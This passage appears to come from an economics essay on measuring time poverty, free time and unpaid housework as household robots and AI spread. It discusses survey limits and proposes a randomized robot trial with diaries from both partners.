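Wife: 168 − 68 − 0.9 × 62 − 50 = −5.8 hours

Husband: 168 − 68 − 0.1 × 62 − 50 = 43.8 hours

The couple has 100 hours for 62 hours of work under Vickery's method, so they have no deficit, but under the Levy method the wife is time-poor and her husband isn't. If paid help costs $15 an hour, her deficit adds about $4,500 a year to the family's poverty line, so the family would count as poor even with an income $3,000 above the standard line.

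In 2022, 29 percent of employed American women aged 18 to 64 were time-poor by this measure, compared with 21 percent of employed men. Counting the cost of time deficits raised the poverty rate among employed people from 6.6 to 9.2 percent. Between 2007 and 2022, the average time-poverty rate was 44 percent for married mothers with jobs, 25 percent for married fathers, and 39 percent for both single mothers and single fathers.

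These rates depend on some rough estimates. No single American survey has all the necessary data, so Zacharias and colleagues matched each person in an income survey with two similar people who had kept time diaries, one for a weekday and one for a weekend day. A wife's share of the housework therefore comes from the diaries of four other people, two who resemble her and two who resemble her husband.

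The measure would also need to change before it could track household robots. It bases the required hours on what households near the poverty line do, and few of those households will own a robot soon. Suppose the wife in the example actually does 45 hours of unpaid work and her husband 5, and a robot takes over 20 of hers. Her share falls from 90 to 83 percent. If the requirement stays at 62 hours, she still has a deficit of almost two hours, but if it also falls by 20 hours, she has 15 hours to spare.

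Counting the time-poor also misses partial gains. If a machine cut a mother's time deficit from 20 hours to 5, she would still count as time-poor. Reports should therefore give the average size of the deficit alongside the number of people who have one.

Another approach, which Zacharias attributes to Tania Burchardt, is to check whether people who are short of time could afford enough paid help to make up the shortfall. Suppose a mother is six hours short each week and her household has $60 a week more than the poverty line. If help costs $20 an hour, she can buy only three hours, but at $10 she can buy all six. This would be a good way to track whether cheaper robots make free time affordable for poorer families, although it doesn't show whether those families buy the help.

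### Free time and the freedom to choose it

Rice, Goodin and Parpo (2006), in *The Temporal Welfare State*, argue that researchers should measure the time people could have to themselves, instead of the time they end up with. They compare someone who chooses to work very long hours to a millionaire who spends everything she has. Nobody would call her poor. They define discretionary time as:

Discretionary time = 168 − necessary paid work − necessary unpaid work − necessary personal care

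Necessary paid work is the time a person needs, at their own wage, to earn their share of a poverty-line income, which is half the median income. The calculation allows for taxes, benefits, child-care costs and commuting. Necessary unpaid work is half the median time that similar households spend on it, split between the adults in proportion to what each actually does. For personal care the researchers used 80 percent of the median, because half would leave only about five hours a day for sleeping, eating and washing.

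This measure can change which partner appears to gain more time. Suppose half of each partner's unpaid work in the first couple was necessary, both before and after they got the robot. Her necessary unpaid work then falls from 15 hours to 11 and his from 7.5 to 5.5. If their other necessary time stays the same, she gains four hours of discretionary time and he gains two. He gained four hours of actual free time and she gained none, because she used the time she saved for paid work.

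Discretionary time counts all paid work beyond what is needed to reach the poverty line as a choice, but many employees can't choose their hours. Zacharias similarly objects that workers usually have more say over how they spend their money than over how long they work. The measure also treats rising standards as a necessity. If most families respond to robots by cleaning more, the median time spent on housework goes up, and so does the time the measure counts as necessary for everyone. Actual free time is therefore the better main measure, with discretionary time as a check on whether people chose the result.

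### Minding, waiting and being interrupted

Most of these measures use only the main activity in a diary. If a woman cooks while looking after a toddler, indicator 5.4.1 counts only the cooking. If a robot cooks instead and she plays with the child, an hour moves from housework to care. Her total unpaid work and free time stay the same, though the hour is probably easier.

Much more care happens in the background than as a main activity. In 2022, American mothers spent about 12 hours a week on child care as their main activity, but 47.6 hours when the Gender Equity Policy Institute also counted time they spent minding a child while doing something else. Time diaries record some of those hours as leisure.

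A mother watching television while her baby sleeps has free time in a time-use diary, but she can't go for a run. Neither can someone who has to stay near a laundry robot in case it gets stuck. Surveys could ask whether the person was free to leave home at the time.

Most people also value two unbroken hours of leisure more than eight scattered quarter-hours. Existing time diaries can measure how fragmented leisure is, as Sevilla and colleagues showed. Diaries rarely capture planning and remembering, but people could be prompted by phone at random times to report what they are thinking about. Researchers should report this time separately, because adding it to the time spent on main activities would make days total more than 24 hours.

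### Counting loads as well as hours

To detect rising standards, researchers need to know how much work a household gets done as well as how long it takes. For laundry, hours are the number of loads, N, times the hours per load, t. With 0 for before the machine and 1 for after:

Fall in hours = N₀(t₀ − t₁) − t₁(N₁ − N₀)

The first term is the task saving, which is the time saved on the original amount of laundry, and the second is the time spent on extra loads. Suppose a family washes four loads a week at 1.5 hours each, and a robot cuts the time per load to 0.75 hours. The task saving is three hours. If the family then washes six loads, the extra two take 1.5 hours, so total laundry time falls by only 1.5 hours, half the task saving.

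A diary alone would show a fall from 6 hours to 4.5, but the same fall would appear if the robot were half as useful and the family washed no more than before. Washing machines and robots that keep logs could count the loads automatically.

Extra loads of laundry don't always mean higher standards. The family may have had a baby or stopped using a dry cleaner, so researchers would also need to record household size and spending on services. For meals, they could count how many the family cooked, how many it bought, and how many dishes each cooked meal had. To measure how clean floors are, they would need an inspection or photographs. Counting doesn't work well for care, because nobody can say how many bedtime stories a fixed standard of care would include.

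### Small surveys and one-sided answers

The American Time Use Survey collected nearly 252,000 interviews from 2003 to 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *ATUS Overview*. That averages fewer than 11,500 a year. If 2 percent of households owned a capable robot, about 230 interviews a year would be with owners. Assuming daily housework time has a standard deviation of about two hours, one year's average for owners would have a margin of error of about 15 minutes either way. A saving of ten minutes a day, or more than an hour a week, could easily go unnoticed.

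Coyle points out that most OECD countries collect this information less often than the United States does. Sixty countries have data for indicator 5.4.1 from 2010–14, but only 32 have data from 2020–24. The harmonized European survey takes place about once a decade (data.europa.eu). Martinez Mendiola's *Patterns and inequalities in leisure time allocation across 13 European countries* therefore relies on diaries from 2008 to 2015 to study parents' leisure, and these predate the use of chatbots to plan meals.

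The 2025 government shutdown weakened even the American data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Federal Government Shutdown* explains that the diaries have a six-week gap, and that response rates among the people affected stayed low afterward. Diaries from 12 November to 30 December represent the whole fourth quarter, so Thanksgiving and the weeks before Christmas count for nearly twice as much as usual. Time use has varied little by season in the past, but the bureau can't quantify the effect on its 2025 figures. Small changes between 2024 and 2026 will therefore be hard to interpret.

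Surveys that ask one partner about both can also give different results depending on which partner answers. In the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American survey, either spouse can answer for the household. In its data from 1999 to 2023, when wives answered, the higher-earning partner did less housework, as bargaining models predict. When husbands answered, the same households showed a curved pattern that fits theories of gender norms, in which couples make up for a wife's higher earnings by dividing housework more traditionally. The comparison depends on the only about a quarter of couples who ever changed who answered, but it suggests that part of the dispute between the two theories comes from who filled in the survey. A study of home robots that questioned only one partner could have the same problem.

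### Household production accounts

Household production accounts put a money value on unpaid work. Zacharias and colleagues cite a Bureau of Economic Analysis estimate that including this value would have raised American GDP by about 25 percent, or $5.32 trillion, in 2020. They also cite a Levy Institute study that valued household production at about 63 percent of what the average household spent on consumption in 2019. The two studies define and value the work differently.

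These accounts help economists interpret growth. Coyle notes that growth in Britain and the United States looked stronger in the 1970s and 1980s partly because married women were moving into paid work. GDP counted their new jobs but had never counted the housework those jobs replaced. AI could make growth look weaker if families use it to do for themselves what they used to pay for.

Statisticians usually value unpaid work by multiplying hours by a wage, so a labour-saving machine can appear to reduce the value of what a household produces. If a family cuts its housework from 20 hours a week to 15 and the wage is $15 an hour, the weekly value falls from $300 to $225, even if the meals are as good and the floors as clean as before. Counting the machine as household equipment would offset part of this fall. Valuing the meals and clean clothes at market prices would avoid the problem, but statisticians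 would need counts of household output, the same counts that reveal rising standards.

The 2025 System of National Accounts, the UN's revised rulebook for measuring economies, still leaves unpaid housework and care out of GDP but encourages countries to value them in separate accounts. UN guidance for indicator 5.4.1 lists the 2025 edition as a reference but still takes its concepts from the 2008 edition. Separate accounts would show how much work moves between homes and businesses, but they would show who gains time only if they also listed hours by sex and income.

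### A trial with diaries from both partners

A workable study would recruit couples and single parents with a range of incomes. A lottery would give half of the households a robot straight away and the rest one a year later. All the adults in a household would keep time diaries for the same weekday and the same weekend day before anyone received a robot, after three months and after a year. The promise of a robot should keep the second group filling in their diaries.

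| What to record | Where it would come from |
|---|---|
| Free time, paid work and unpaid work of each adult | Diaries, with space for secondary activities |
| Interruptions and being on call | Diaries and phone prompts |
| Loads washed, meals cooked, rooms cleaned | Machine logs and a short weekly list |
| Use of AI and robots, including time spent helping them | Device logs and diaries |
| Each adult's income and working hours, and who chose the hours | Questionnaires to both partners |
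| Cleaners, babysitters and bought meals | Household spending records |

The effect on free time, F, would be:

Time gain = (F₁ − F₀ with access) − (F₁ − F₀ while waiting)

Researchers would calculate this separately for women and men and for each income group. If women's free time rose by three hours a week with access and by one hour while waiting, their gain from access would be two hours. If men's rose by four hours with access and one hour while waiting, their gain would be three hours, so both groups would gain time but men would gain more.

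The number of households depends heavily on how large the saving is. A common rule of thumb for the number needed in each group is:

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of free time and δ is the smallest gain worth detecting. If σ is 2.5 hours a day, detecting a gain of half an hour a day takes about 400 households in each group. Detecting half an hour a week, the saving the Google study assumed for AI, would take nearly 20,000. Comparing three income groups would triple these numbers, and comparing women's gains with their male partners' could take even more couples. Such a trial is therefore realistic for robots that save several hours a week. For software, researchers would do better to time the paperwork and treat free time as a secondary outcome.

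Researchers can't keep the waiting group from using free chatbots. They could instead assign the other group a paid AI agent and help with setting it up, then divide the measured effect by the difference in use between the groups, as the researchers in Tangier did with water connections. If the help raised use by only 50 percentage points, the study would need four times as many households as if it raised use by 100.

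Cost is the main obstacle to a robot trial. At $7,999 each, 1,200 Isaac 1 robots, enough for 400 households in each of three income groups, would cost about $9.6 million before the waiting groups got theirs. A cheaper option is to use the existing waiting list for Tau's cleaning service. If the company drew names from it at random, researchers would only have to pay for the diaries. Everyone on the list wants the service, which removes much of the selection bias, but the results would apply only to people keen enough to sign up. A city that offered robot cleaning to carers or single parents could hold a similar lottery and learn about households that can't afford the service.

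A year may be too short for standards to settle. Some of the pressure to raise them also comes from other families, so a robot trial could vary how many households on each block get a robot, as in the plan for the Bogotá washing-machine trial, and check whether neighbours without one start cleaning more.
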